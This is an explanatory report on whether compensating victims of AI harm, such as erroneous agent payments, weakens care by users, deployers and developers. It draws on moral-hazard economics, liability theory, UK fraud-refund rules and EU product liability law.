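# Does compensating victims of AI harm reduce the care that users, deployers and developers take?

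## What no-fault compensation is and whose care it could affect

No-fault compensation is payment to a harmed person without proof that anyone was to blame. Many countries use it for workplace injuries, and some use it for car crashes or vaccine injuries. Some legal scholars now want it for harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes. The usual worry is that people who expect someone else to cover their losses will take less care to avoid them. Whether this holds for AI depends largely on who could have prevented the harm and whose money funds the compensation.

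*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the UK law firm Ashfords, describes a hypothetical case in which a business tells an AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. The agent misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Normally the supplier would owe the second payment back, but suppose it has gone bankrupt and the £8,000 cannot be recovered. Someone has to bear that loss, even though the business gave the agent authority to pay, the bank carried out a valid instruction, and the company that built the agent never saw the invoice.

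### Care and moral hazard

Care is the money, time or attention a party spends to make harm less likely or less severe. Reading an AI agent's list of planned payments is care, and so is calling the bank within an hour of spotting a duplicate payment, because a quick call sometimes gets the money back. Moral hazard is a fall in care that happens because someone else will bear the loss.

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Say that a weekly look at the payment list costs the business £5 of an employee's time and lowers the chance of losing £8,000 that week from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The look saves £8 on average, so it pays. Now let some scheme refund a share *s* of every such loss. The business gains from a precaution only if

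cost of the precaution < (1 − *s*) × fall in probability × size of the loss.

With a full refund, checking saves the business nothing, so it has no financial reason to check. With a refund of half, checking saves it £4 on average, still less than the £5 the check costs. In this example, any refund above 37.5% of the loss stops the checking, although a check would still save the business and the scheme £8 between them on average. The calculation assumes that people know the odds and respond only to money. Real people do neither reliably, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from evidence.

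False claims are a separate problem from carelessness. Someone may inflate a loss or report one that never happened, and a false claim by a person who was not a victim is first-party fraud. Economists often call both problems moral hazard, "ex ante" for carelessness before the loss and "ex post" for claims behaviour after it. This report separates them because they need different remedies. Requiring bank records can expose an invented invoice, but it does nothing about an employee who has stopped reading the payment list. The distinction also matters when interpreting statistics, because a rise in claims after a scheme opens may mean that victims have grown careless, that fraudsters have arrived, or that honest people who used to keep quiet now have a reason to report.

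### Developers, deployers, users and bystanders

The US law firm Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* lists the user, the developer of the AI system, and the entity that makes the system available as parties that might be responsible for a wrong payment. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user relies on it. A fourth party is the bystander, who is affected by the system without choosing to be.

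Developers take care mostly by testing. Ashfords describes an agent that keeps acting after a model change alters how it interprets a user's instructions. A careful developer would run old instructions through the new version before release and hold that version back if it led to different payments.

The deployer in a payment case might be a financial technology firm that runs the app. It takes care by capping payment amounts, limiting payments to approved payees, requiring fresh confirmation in certain cases, providing a working stop button, and recording what the agent did and why. A rule that flagged two payments against one invoice number would probably have prevented the £8,000 loss at very little cost, and the firm was better placed to write it than the developer or the bank.

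Users show care by giving clear instructions and checking results. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes an agent that books a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It chooses nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. An instruction such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" would have helped. But a user who approves each purchase loses most of the benefit of having an agent, and Wagman calls such an agent no more than a faster checkout button. So it isn't always bad for users to check less, but it is harmful when they skip checks that would have prevented losses greater than the effort of checking.

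Bystanders often can't do anything to prevent harm from AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a foreign bribery scandal. He considered suing OpenAI, its developer, but the claim did not proceed. A prompt complaint might limit the damage once he knew of the error, but nothing he did beforehand would have kept his name out of the chatbot's answers. Compensating someone in his position could hardly make him careless, so it could only affect how much care the firms take.

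The roles sometimes overlap. A bank that trains its own assistant is both developer and deployer, and a business that sets up an agent for its own accounts is both deployer and user. When different companies hold the roles, the power to prevent harm is divided among them. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US company. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the US company's is legally unsettled.

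### Who can end up paying

The law can leave a loss with the person who suffered it. That person then has every reason to be careful, while the firms have little reason to be, beyond the risk of losing customers.

The law can make a liable party pay, which shifts the incentive to take care to that party. This incentive weakens as it becomes more likely that victims won't claim or will fail to prove their case. Wagman gives the example of the card industry's switch to chips, when new rules put certain counterfeit-fraud losses on whichever party had not adopted the technology, giving it a strong reason to upgrade.

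A compensation fund or an insurer can pay victims instead. A compensation fund is a pool of money raised from firms or the state. Pooling spreads each loss across all the contributors, so a careless firm bears little of the cost of the harm it causes unless its contributions rise with its own claims (experience rating) or the fund recovers the money from whoever was at fault (recourse).

No-fault compensation and compensation funds often appear together, but neither requires the other. A rule can require a particular firm to pay from its own money without proof that it did wrong. Conversely, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the pool that pays victims of uninsured drivers in the UK, generally expects the victim to show that the driver was to blame. The difference matters for the argument about incentives because an objection to pooling is not an objection to paying without fault, or vice versa.

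### How the law treats AI harm in December 2026

When money is lost, contracts mostly determine who bears the loss. Ashfords warns that each company in the payment chain may describe itself as a mere technical intermediary, so that every contract places liability on someone else. Several large US banks rewrote their customer terms in the autumn of 2026. The changes covered in The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) make customers fully liable for wrong transfers by their AI assistants. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) names three of the banks. Bank of America is also limiting agents' access to deposits until it has protocols for deciding who is liable, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

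Wagman writes that no rule decides who bears the loss when an agent stays within its budget but departs from its instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) finds the division of risk between customers and financial institutions "sufficiently clear", even though no US law deals specifically with agents. These views are compatible, because the customer usually loses against the bank but may still sue the platform that supplied the agent for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, and the outcome of such a claim is unpredictable.

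The UK has yet to decide whether its rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. HM Treasury invited views on this in its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026. An IMF note of April 2026 explains that, under payment law, each order should generally trace back to an instruction from the account holder. But an agent working under a standing mandate may make a payment without an individual instruction.

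People have better protection against injury and property damage in the European Union. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, updated them in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand is a manufacturer. It is liable for physical injury, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data even if it was not at fault, and no contract clause can remove this protection for victims.

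Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that faulty updates and failures to supply security updates can trigger liability as long as the manufacturer controls the software. The revision also abolishes a rule that made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage. National law may miss the deadline. On 4 December, for example, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

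This kind of liability without fault still differs substantially from no-fault compensation through a fund. The victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, though courts may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the business with the duplicate invoice nor Wagman's family with the wrong flights would receive anything under it.

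In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the product rules, the AI Liability Directive, mainly to ease the burden of proof for victims who sue over fault rather than under those rules. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, citing the need for simpler rules and competitiveness. Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI firms to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, sufficient. Kokalari's point has some force for prevention, but the AI Act works through safety duties and fines, and the fines do not go to the person harmed.

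Private insurance fills a little of the gap. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from generative AI, particularly chatbot errors, and argues that insurance lets firms compensate outsiders before working out which companies in a chain were at fault. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed protocol, ARS, which would govern how parties lock up funds, file claims and trigger reimbursement when an AI agent fails. Its designers concede that pricing the risk is the main bottleneck. Dedicated compensation funds for AI harm are still only proposals.

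### Why UK fraud refunds are a useful comparison

No AI compensation fund is in operation, so nobody can measure how one affects care. The closest recent experience is in British banking. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks a person into sending a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as the tax office or as a builder with a changed account number. UK victims lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year to it, so both customers and banks have a serious reason to take care.

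The victim of APP fraud also plays a part in the loss. They looked at a request, perhaps dismissed a warning, and approved the payment, whereas someone whose card details were stolen may have done nothing at all. A user who gives an agent a vague instruction and approves the result is in a similar position to the APP victim. If refunds make anyone less careful, they should do so among people whose own decision completes the loss.

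Researchers can also compare behaviour before and after the refunds changed, because the dates are known. From May 2019, banks that had signed a voluntary code refunded blameless victims, and since 7 October 2024 the law has required payment firms to refund most victims. The comparison has an obvious weakness. As Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025) points out, the refund rules assume that a human decides to pay, and an agent that falls for a phishing email does not become more or less careful depending on who will refund its owner.

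## The view that compensation makes people careless

The claim that compensation makes people careless comes from the study of insurance. A refund promised in advance works much like an insurance policy, except that the person it protects pays no visible premium. Arguments about policyholders therefore apply fairly directly to bank customers who expect refunds, and perhaps to users of AI systems. The strongest form of the claim assumes only that people weigh the trouble of a precaution against what it saves them, not that they are dishonest or reckless.

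### From bad character to ordinary incentives

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term "moral hazard" to nineteenth-century fire insurance. Insurers then used it to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation. They also called some people moral hazards and tried to avoid insuring them.

Economists kept the term "moral hazard" but dropped the judgement of character it carried. Kenneth Arrow brought the term into health economics in 1963. In *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Grignon, Hurley and colleagues recount that he used it for the tendency of insured patients to consume more treatment than uninsured patients with the same illness. He regarded this as a "practical limitation on the use of insurance".

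Mark Pauly went further in 1968, writing that the extra treatment was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior" (quoted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*). All policyholders share the cost of one patient's extra visit, so that patient saves almost nothing by skipping it. Pauly concluded that some medical costs should go uninsured even if everybody dislikes risk. In a published reply, Arrow agreed that complete insurance is no longer ideal once it changes how much treatment people want.

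Both men were writing mainly about spending after an illness has begun, so their papers are the wrong ones to cite for the claim that bank refunds make people careless. The relevant paper is Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979). Shavell studied a person who can spend money to make an accident less likely, and he treated separately the cases where the insurer can and can't observe that care.

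An insurer who could see everything a policyholder does would simply write the required care into the contract. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023), a review of the theory since Arrow, points out that a policy can specify the number of fire extinguishers in a building but not how much attention a driver pays to the road. The policyholder alone decides whatever the contract leaves open. The US judge Frank Easterbrook described the result in a 2003 ruling: "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks". A Cato Institute article quotes him but disagrees, arguing that insurers can often reduce moral hazard.

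### Why care stops too early

Take one person facing one possible loss, much as Shavell did. The person spends *x* pounds on care, counting time and attention as money. The chance of harm is *p(x)*, which falls as care rises, though each extra pound lowers it by less than the pound before. If the harm happens, the person loses *L* pounds, of which someone else refunds a share *s*. The person also suffers *N*, the part that no payment restores, such as distress and lost time. A person who wants the lowest average cost chooses *x* to minimise

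*x* + *p(x)*[(1 − *s*)*L* + *N*].

The sensible place to stop is where one more pound of care saves exactly one pound:

−*p′(x)*[(1 − *s*)*L* + *N*] = 1.

Here −*p′(x)* is the fall in the chance of harm that the last pound buys. For everyone taken together the refund makes no difference to the size of the loss, because it only moves *L* from the victim to whoever pays. The best level of care for society therefore satisfies

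−*p′(x)*(*L* + *N*) = 1.

Whenever *s* is above zero, the bracket in the person's condition is smaller than the one in society's, because the person ignores *sL*, which somebody else will pay. For the product still to equal 1, −*p′(x)* must be larger, which happens only at a lower level of care.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that a person who spends *x* pounds on care faces a chance of harm of *p(x)* = 0.04*e*^(−*x*/5), which is 4% with no care. Let the refundable loss *L* be £400 and the distress *N* be £100. Without a refund, the person spends £6.93 on care and the chance of harm falls to 1%. A refund of half the loss cuts spending to £4.38, and the chance rises to about 1.7%. With a full refund, the person spends nothing, because even the first pound of care would reduce expected distress by less than 80p.

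Most everyday precautions, however, are all-or-nothing. Someone about to send a £400 deposit to a builder either rings the builder on a known number to confirm the account details or doesn't. Suppose the call takes £5 worth of the customer's time and cuts the chance of fraud from 4% to 1%, with *N* again at £100. The call is worth 3% of whatever the customer would still lose if defrauded.

| Refund | Customer's remaining stake | Value of the call to the customer | Does the customer call? | Average cost to everyone |
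|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £500 | £15 | Yes | £10 |
| All but a £100 excess | £200 | £6 | Yes | £10 |
| Full | £100 | £3 | No | £20 |

The last column shows the average loss, whoever bears it, plus the cost of the call if the customer makes it. A full refund doubles that total, even though the call costs the same and is just as effective.

The excess, the first part of the loss that the claimant bears, encourages as much care here as refusing compensation altogether, and the victim still gets £300 back. Any excess above about £67 would be enough.

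Whoever pays the refund gains most from the excess, because their average loss per payment falls from £16 under a full refund to £3. The customer is £3 worse off with the excess, counting the call and the distress. A customer who had to buy the cover at cost would still choose the excess, because the cover would be £13 cheaper and leave them £10 better off overall. Bank customers never see such a price, so they have no reason to ask for an excess.

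### How much compensation the theory allows

The calculation so far ignores that most people dislike risk, which is why insurance exists. Parra and Winter account for this and prove that some cover is always better than none, even when it makes people less careful. They also prove that full cover is never best if the insurer can't observe how careful people are.

Giving a little cover to someone who has none removes the most frightening part of the risk and only slightly weakens the incentive to take care. Taking a little cover away from someone who is fully insured exposes them to almost no risk but gives them a reason to be careful again. Both proofs assume that the insurer just breaks even and that the policyholder chooses how careful to be after signing. Even at its strongest, then, this view is an argument for incomplete compensation, not for leaving victims with nothing.

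The best form of partial cover depends on whether care affects the chance of a loss or its size. Parra and Winter credit the economist Bengt Holmström with showing in 1979 that if care affects only the chance of a loss, the best contract has a fixed excess and pays everything beyond it. If care affects only the size of the loss, the contract should pay small losses in full and leave the policyholder with part of the large ones, to give them a reason to keep losses small.

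Bank transfers do not fit neatly into either case. Ringing the builder changes the chance of being defrauded, while paying a deposit instead of the full price changes how much is at risk. Customers also know the amount before they decide how hard to check, which Holmström's result does not account for. A flat £100 excess gives someone sending £10,000 no more reason to ring than someone sending £400, although the call would protect far more money. An excess set as a percentage of the loss would give customers more reason to check larger payments, but it would also leave some victims with very large losses.

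### The UK banking industry's version

In 2022 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees payment networks in the UK, proposed making payment firms refund nearly all victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Firms could refuse a refund only for first-party fraud or gross negligence, and vulnerable customers would be refunded even if grossly negligent. UK Finance (2022), the trade body for around 300 banks and finance firms, objected in a formal response that December. It argued that customers who knew they would almost certainly get a refund, "no matter their actions", would lose the incentive to take sensible precautions. Its members stood to pay for those refunds, so the argument needs checking, but it is a serious one that follows the economics closely and cites an earlier handbook chapter by Winter.

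The dispute was largely over how careless a customer had to be to lose compensation. UK Finance understood gross negligence as severe and reckless disregard of a clear risk, and said a firm would have to show that the customer had recognised the danger and gone ahead anyway. Very few cases would meet that test. UK Finance argued that excusing any lesser carelessness "risks moral hazard across customers".

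In place of the single exception it proposed what lawyers call contributory negligence. If a customer's carelessness helped the scam succeed, the refund would shrink in proportion, and the sending and receiving firms would split the remainder equally. The questions for judging carelessness would be simple ones:

- Did the customer make any basic checks before paying?
- Did they go ahead although Confirmation of Payee, the service that compares the name typed in with the name on the account, had reported a mismatch?
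- Did they ignore a directly relevant warning or recommendation from the bank?
- Did they give misleading answers when the bank questioned the payment?

A customer whom a sufficiently sophisticated deception had taken in, or whose vulnerability left them unable to protect themselves, would still get a refund.

In theory, this is a better design than a flat excess. In the builder example, a customer who makes the call and still loses the money would recover the full £400. The call is worth making if a customer who skips it loses just over an eighth of the refund, about £50. But this works only if the bank can tell careful customers from careless ones. A name mismatch or an ignored warning leaves a record in the bank's system, while a phone call to a builder may leave none that the bank can see. UK Finance's list is strongest where the bank had already intervened and weakest on the ordinary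 checks customers make themselves.

UK Finance also thought the regulator's proposed excess was too small to matter. It would be at most £35, and firms could choose whether to apply it. The builder example supports this view. With £35 plus the distress at stake, the call is worth £4.05 to the customer, who skips it. Banks could already deduct up to £35 from refunds of unauthorised payments, but hardly any did, because the deduction cost more in administration and complaints than it brought in. One UK Finance member suggested a percentage of the claim instead.

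The industry also wanted an upper limit on refunds, partly so that customers would put less money at risk in a single payment. That fits the theory for care that changes the size of a loss. It fits the purpose of insurance much less well, because a cap reduces cover for the people with the largest losses, who most need it. UK Finance seems to have recognised this problem, since it also asked for a special process so that the limit would not disadvantage customers with higher-value claims. The more reliably that process paid out, the less the limit would encourage caution.

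UK Finance doubted that a small excess would make people more cautious when they believe a transaction is genuine. But if someone suspects nothing, the prospect of a refund can't be why they don't check either, which is a more awkward problem for the argument. The best reply is that caution is partly a habit, formed before any particular scam, and that people may let it slip if mistakes stop costing them money. That is plausible, but it makes the effect slower and more indirect than it appears in the algebra.

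UK Finance's evidence was thin. It relied on economic theory and one randomised study from Mexico, in which people given health insurance used less preventive care, such as flu jabs. It also disclosed that one of its own members had run a similar refund policy for over three years and did not believe it had led to moral hazard. Other members replied that nobody had shown this firm's experience would hold for the whole industry. They were right, but nobody had shown that their own fears were justified across the industry either.

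Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the same reasoning to insurance for companies that develop advanced AI. Trout writes that greater cover creates more potential moral hazard. The remedies he lists include deductibles, monitoring, and refusing claims when the policyholder has been grossly negligent. The last is close to the rule that UK Finance considered too lenient for bank customers.

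### When distress keeps people careful

The obvious objection is that money is often the smaller part of the harm. Health economists have long made this point about illness. Grignon and colleagues explain that their field treats carelessness about health as a minor issue, because no insurance policy covers the pain or the risk of dying, and it is hard to believe that people take risks with their health because someone else will pay the bill.

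In the model this is a claim that *N* is large. If *N* is £2,000 rather than £100 on the invented curve, and the loss is still £400, a full refund cuts spending on care only from £14.77, the best level, to £13.86. That is a drop of about 6%, and it raises the chance of harm from roughly 0.21% to 0.25%. The designers of a compensation scheme shouldn't worry much about a drop that small. *N* may be large in much of APP fraud. UK Finance itself wrote that the loss of life savings can have life-changing effects, and someone who has sent money for months to an invented lover loses more than the money.

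Purchase scams, in which a person pays for goods that never arrive, are different. They made up 56% of UK cases in the first half of 2022, and 90% of them involved less than £1,000. UK Finance said they rarely involve elaborate manipulation and mostly do no lasting emotional or financial harm. For a buyer who has lost £300 on a phone that doesn't exist, a refund may restore nearly everything except the time spent claiming it. The same is probably true of a user whose AI agent books the wrong hotel, or of an employee who approves a duplicate invoice with the company's money.

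The time and trouble of claiming also count towards *N*, and the payer controls them. The regulator wanted most refunds made within 48 hours. A quick, painless refund is kinder to victims, but it also removes some of their incentive to avoid the next loss. Slow forms would restore that incentive, but they would burden every victim and benefit no one else, whereas an excess at least leaves the money with whoever pays the refunds.

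Baker argues more broadly that economists exaggerate how strongly real insurance changes behaviour and undervalue what it does for the injured, the sick and the poor. Economists can't rebut him with the algebra, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

### What should happen if the view is right

The view is useful partly because it can be tested. If it is right, more generous refunds should first increase low-value losses, but the rise should vary between payments. Suppose a check costs £5 and cuts the chance of fraud by three percentage points. Nobody would check a £40 pair of shoes with or without refunds, and someone moving their life savings would check either way. Refunds change care only where the total harm is above about £167 and the unrefundable part is below that. Losses of a few hundred pounds on ordinary purchases should therefore grow the most, while losses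 in romance scams should barely move. Claim counts alone won't settle this, because reporting may rise as well.

If compensation makes people careless, victims who have had a refund should also lose money again more often than similar victims whom the bank turned down, because they know that the system works and how much effort a claim takes. The victims compared have to be similar because loneliness or poor eyesight can expose the same person to fraud twice, whatever the bank does.

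If refunds make customers careless, customers should also become more willing to click through warnings. To test this, researchers can compare the share who go ahead after seeing the same warning on the same kind of payment, before and after refunds improve. But banks tend to rewrite their warnings when the refund rules change, which spoils the comparison. Better refunds may also lead banks to do more prevention themselves, which can hide a fall in customers' care.

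Comparing bank transfers with payments that the refund rules don't cover, such as cash, can help test this view. If refunds make customers careless with transfers, customers should not become equally careless with cash. Any carelessness the rules cause should also appear first among customers who know they are covered, since people who have never heard of the rules can't have relaxed because of them.

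## The view that care depends on who pays

A refund only moves a loss from the victim to whoever pays, so the payer gains a reason to prevent it. On this view, refunds can weaken a bank customer's incentive to check a payment and still reduce harm overall, provided the bank's extra effort prevents more harm than the customer's reduced checking allows.

### The party who can prevent the harm most cheaply

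Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, gave the idea its best-known form in 1970. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that Calabresi's "least-cost avoider" is whichever party, injurer or victim, can avoid an accident at the lower cost.

Suppose that, in the example of the £400 payment to a builder, either the bank or the customer could stop the fraud completely. The bank could check the receiving account at a cost of £1 per payment, or the customer could make the £5 phone call. If the customer bears the loss, the customer rings, because £5 is less than the £16 expected loss (4% of £400). If the bank bears it, the bank checks and the customer can safely stop ringing. The refund makes the customer less careful, but it cuts the cost of preventing the fraud from £5 to £1 per payment.

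Shavell points out that Calabresi's idea assumes one step by either party is enough. There may also be more than one kind of cheapest party. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, distinguish the party who can most cheaply reduce a risk, the party who can best bear it, and the party who can most cheaply cut back on the risky activity. A bank is usually better at bearing losses because it spreads them over many accounts, but the customer may find it easier to give up a doubtful purchase.

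Deceived victims often can't take much useful care. If the real chance of fraud is 4% but a convincing email leads the customer to put it at 0.1%, the phone call seems to save at most 40p, so the customer won't make it even if no refund is available. Refusing a refund punishes this customer without changing what they do. The sending and receiving banks, however, may be able to see that the receiving account opened last week or has taken similar payments from strangers. The argument is weaker when the customer has clear reason to be suspicious, such as an account name that doesn't match.

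A related problem arises when victims can't judge the risk. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) imagines diners who can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. If restaurants don't pay for food poisoning, one that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend more. If restaurants do pay, they clean their kitchens and add the remaining expected losses to their prices. Diners then buy the right number of meals even if they misjudge the risk, provided that money can fully compensate for the harm. Bank customers are in much the same position, since few of them can compare banks' fraud controls.

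### When both sides' care matters

The best result often requires effort from both sides. John Prather Brown built the formal model of this problem for accidents in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). *The Color of Law* (2013) recounts how Robert Cooter used the model in 1985 to explain rules in contract and property law too. *Unity in tort, contract, and property* (2010) gives the example of a contract, where one side can try harder to keep its promise and the other can rely on the promise less.

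Let the payer spend *x* on care and the victim spend *y*. The chance of harm, *p(x, y)*, falls as either spends more, and the harm costs *h*. The best outcome for the two together minimises

*x* + *y* + *p(x, y)h*.

Each party should therefore keep spending on care until one more pound reduces expected harm by only a pound, counting the whole loss *h*. But if the payer bears a share *s* of the loss, the payer counts only *sh* and the victim counts only (1 − *s*)*h*. No value of *s* makes both count the whole loss, because the payer does so only when *s* = 1 and the victim only when *s* = 0.

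In another example, which leaves distress aside, a £400 payment has a 4% chance of fraud if nobody takes care, 2% if either the customer or the bank takes a precaution costing £2.50, and 1% if both do. The average total cost is £16 with no precautions, £10.50 with one and £9 with both (£5 for care and £4 in losses). The second precaution cuts expected losses by £4, so either party will add its precaution to the other's only if it bears more than 62.5% of the loss, which the customer and the bank can't both do.

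| Rule | Bank pays | Customer bears | Who takes the precaution? | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | £0 | £400 | Customer | £10.50 |
| Half refund | £200 | £200 | Only one of them | £10.50 |
| Full refund | £400 | £0 | Bank | £10.50 |
| Full refund only if the customer took the precaution | £400 | £0 | Both | £9 |
| Bank pays £400, customer receives £125 | £400 | £275 | Both | £9 |
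| Bank pays £400 to the state | £400 | £400 | Both | £9 |

### Rules that can keep both sides careful

**A standard of care for the victim.** A court or regulator can decide how much care victims should take and refuse compensation to those who take less. Victims then meet the standard, because otherwise they would bear the whole loss. The payer expects this, so it takes care too, knowing it will have to pay for any harm that still happens. Brown proved that this gets both sides to take care if the standard is set at the right level. UK Finance has proposed a softer version that would reduce refunds in proportion to the victim's carelessness.

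A standard of care works only if someone knows the right level of care and can observe it, and even then it usually covers how people do something, not how often they do it. Shavell describes pedestrians who cross the road carefully but walk too many miles because drivers will compensate them. He proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can get both care and the amount of activity right on both sides, because injurers and victims "cannot each bear all accident losses". Similarly, a bank customer who makes every required check and is sure of a refund has no reason to buy less from strangers on social media.

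Sharing a loss doesn't always reduce care, though. Carbonara and colleagues review research showing that the parties can split a loss without weakening their incentives to be careful if the split applies only when both took proper care. A careless party then still risks bearing the whole loss.

**The payer can be charged more than the victim receives**, which economists call decoupling. In the table, the bank pays £400, the customer receives £125, and the other £275 goes to the state or a fund. The customer still stands to lose enough to take the precaution.

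Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, worked out the theory for a different purpose, which was to save legal costs. In their model, only the injurer takes care. Suppose that a firm pays £1,000 each time a victim sues, and half of all victims sue. A court could double the payment and cut the victim's award until only a quarter of victims sue. Ignoring its own legal costs, the firm would still expect to pay £500 per victim, so it would take just as much care, but there would be half as many lawsuits. Polinsky and Che conclude that the firm's payment should be as high as possible. Some US states already give victims only part of the punitive damages that defendants pay. In certain cases Iowa gave the victim 25% and put the rest into a civil reparations fund.

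In Polinsky and Che's model, victims sue only if the award is worth the expense, so when awards are very small, hardly anyone sues and the firm mostly avoids paying. For large losses, the best award can be higher than the firm's payment, although Polinsky and Che warn that this would tempt people to invent harms. Choi and Sanchirico (2004), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, reject the general case for lower awards after accounting for how the amount at stake affects what each side spends on a lawsuit.

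If the state keeps the whole payment, the injurer and the victim can each face the full loss. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, recommends this for collisions between self-driving cars, where there is no driver to blame. Suppose two such cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each owner has to compensate the other, the payments cancel out and each still bears $25,000, as they would with no liability. If each instead pays $25,000 to the state on top of their own loss, each faces the full $50,000 and has the right incentive to buy a safer car and avoid unnecessary journeys. In Shavell's model, charging the manufacturers works equally well, because they pass the cost on to owners as a fee per mile.

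But victims get nothing from the injurer under this rule, which makes it a poor basis for a compensation scheme. They could buy insurance, but full cover would again weaken their incentive to take care. The rule can also encourage the wrong party to act. In the example with the £1 bank check and the £5 phone call, either precaution is enough. If both sides face the full loss and the bank expects customers to call, the bank gains nothing from checking, so customers may go on making £5 calls when the bank could do a £1 check instead. A full refund avoids this, because the bank can't then count on customers to call.

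Refunds do not compensate for distress, so distress has a similar effect to decoupling. In the table's example, the customer would still take care with a full refund if the distress was equivalent to losing more than £250.

### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

Banks in Britain and the United States once handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals in almost opposite ways. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes how British banks responded when customers reported "phantom withdrawals" that they hadn't made. The banks insisted that their systems were never at fault, and told the customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had defrauded them.

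In the United States, Dorothy Judd disputed several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim that its systems were infallible, since no customer could disprove it. Anderson writes in *Liability and Computer Security* that US banks afterwards had to refund disputed withdrawals within 30 days unless they could prove attempted fraud.

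British bankers said that a rule like this would bring a huge number of false claims. In the United States, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. In riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles, banks used cameras at the machines to settle disputes.

British banks had less reason to look for their own mistakes. When bank staff stole cards and PINs, the withdrawals usually took place near the victim's home, and banks took this as a sign that the customer had been careless. Branches turned complainants away and nobody kept central records, so the banks couldn't see patterns of fraud, and dishonest staff had little fear of being caught. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two in three million transactions. During a lawsuit against the banks, the admitted error rate rose in stages to one in 34,000. In another case, a police constable complained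 about six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception and a court convicted him, although the bank had not properly investigated his withdrawals or the 150 to 200 others its customers were disputing.

One of Anderson's findings doesn't fit the simple version of the view. Although US banks had to pay for fraud, most of them just encrypted PINs in software, while British banks managed PINs with dedicated security hardware. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly as evidence to use against customers' claims. A bank that can avoid paying by appearing secure has a reason to spend money on appearances, so care depends on what excuses a bank from paying as well as on who pays.

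The evidence is only suggestive. Anderson drew on court cases, victims' statements, published work, and interviews with former bank employees and criminals, but did not compare total fraud losses in the two countries. He was also an expert witness for the customers in a case in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million (Anderson, 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). The $15,000 estimate is reassuring for a typical bank, but it would total $150 million a year across the roughly 10,000 US banks that belonged to Visa and Mastercard.

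The comparison also provides little evidence about customers' care, because nobody measured whether Americans became more careless with their cards and PINs. Many victims of phantom withdrawals had done nothing to cause them, and in that respect were closer to bystanders than to victims of APP fraud.

### Murdoch's criticism of conditional refunds

A bank that can refuse a refund because of the customer's conduct has a similar reason to put effort into building a case against the customer. Steven Murdoch, a researcher at University College London, raised this problem in 2018 in *Consultation Response to APP Scams Steering Group Draft Contingent Reimbursement Model Code*, his comments on a draft of the UK's voluntary code.

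Murdoch thought the draft relied too much on warnings, which people stop noticing when they see too many. Under such a code, a bank could show a warning, record that the customer had ignored it, and then decide that a manual check of the payment wasn't worth the expense. He wanted banks to refuse refunds only for gross negligence, the test UK Finance later criticised as too lenient.

He also argued that customers can't be expected to follow advice that contradicts itself. One of his banks wrote that it would never contact him and ask him to transfer money. Another rang him and asked him to move money into a savings account, saying it would be safer there. When he checked with the branch, it confirmed that the call was genuine.

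The draft gave the sending bank a weak incentive to help its customer. If the bank had met its own standard, it wouldn't have to fund the refund, whether it showed that the receiving bank was at fault, which would get the customer a refund, or that the customer was at fault, which wouldn't. It therefore had no financial reason to avoid blaming the customer if that was easier. Murdoch preferred to make the sending bank pay by default, unless it could show that the customer was complicit in the fraud, and let it recover the money from other firms afterwards. Banks are much better equipped than victims to argue with other banks about fraud controls.

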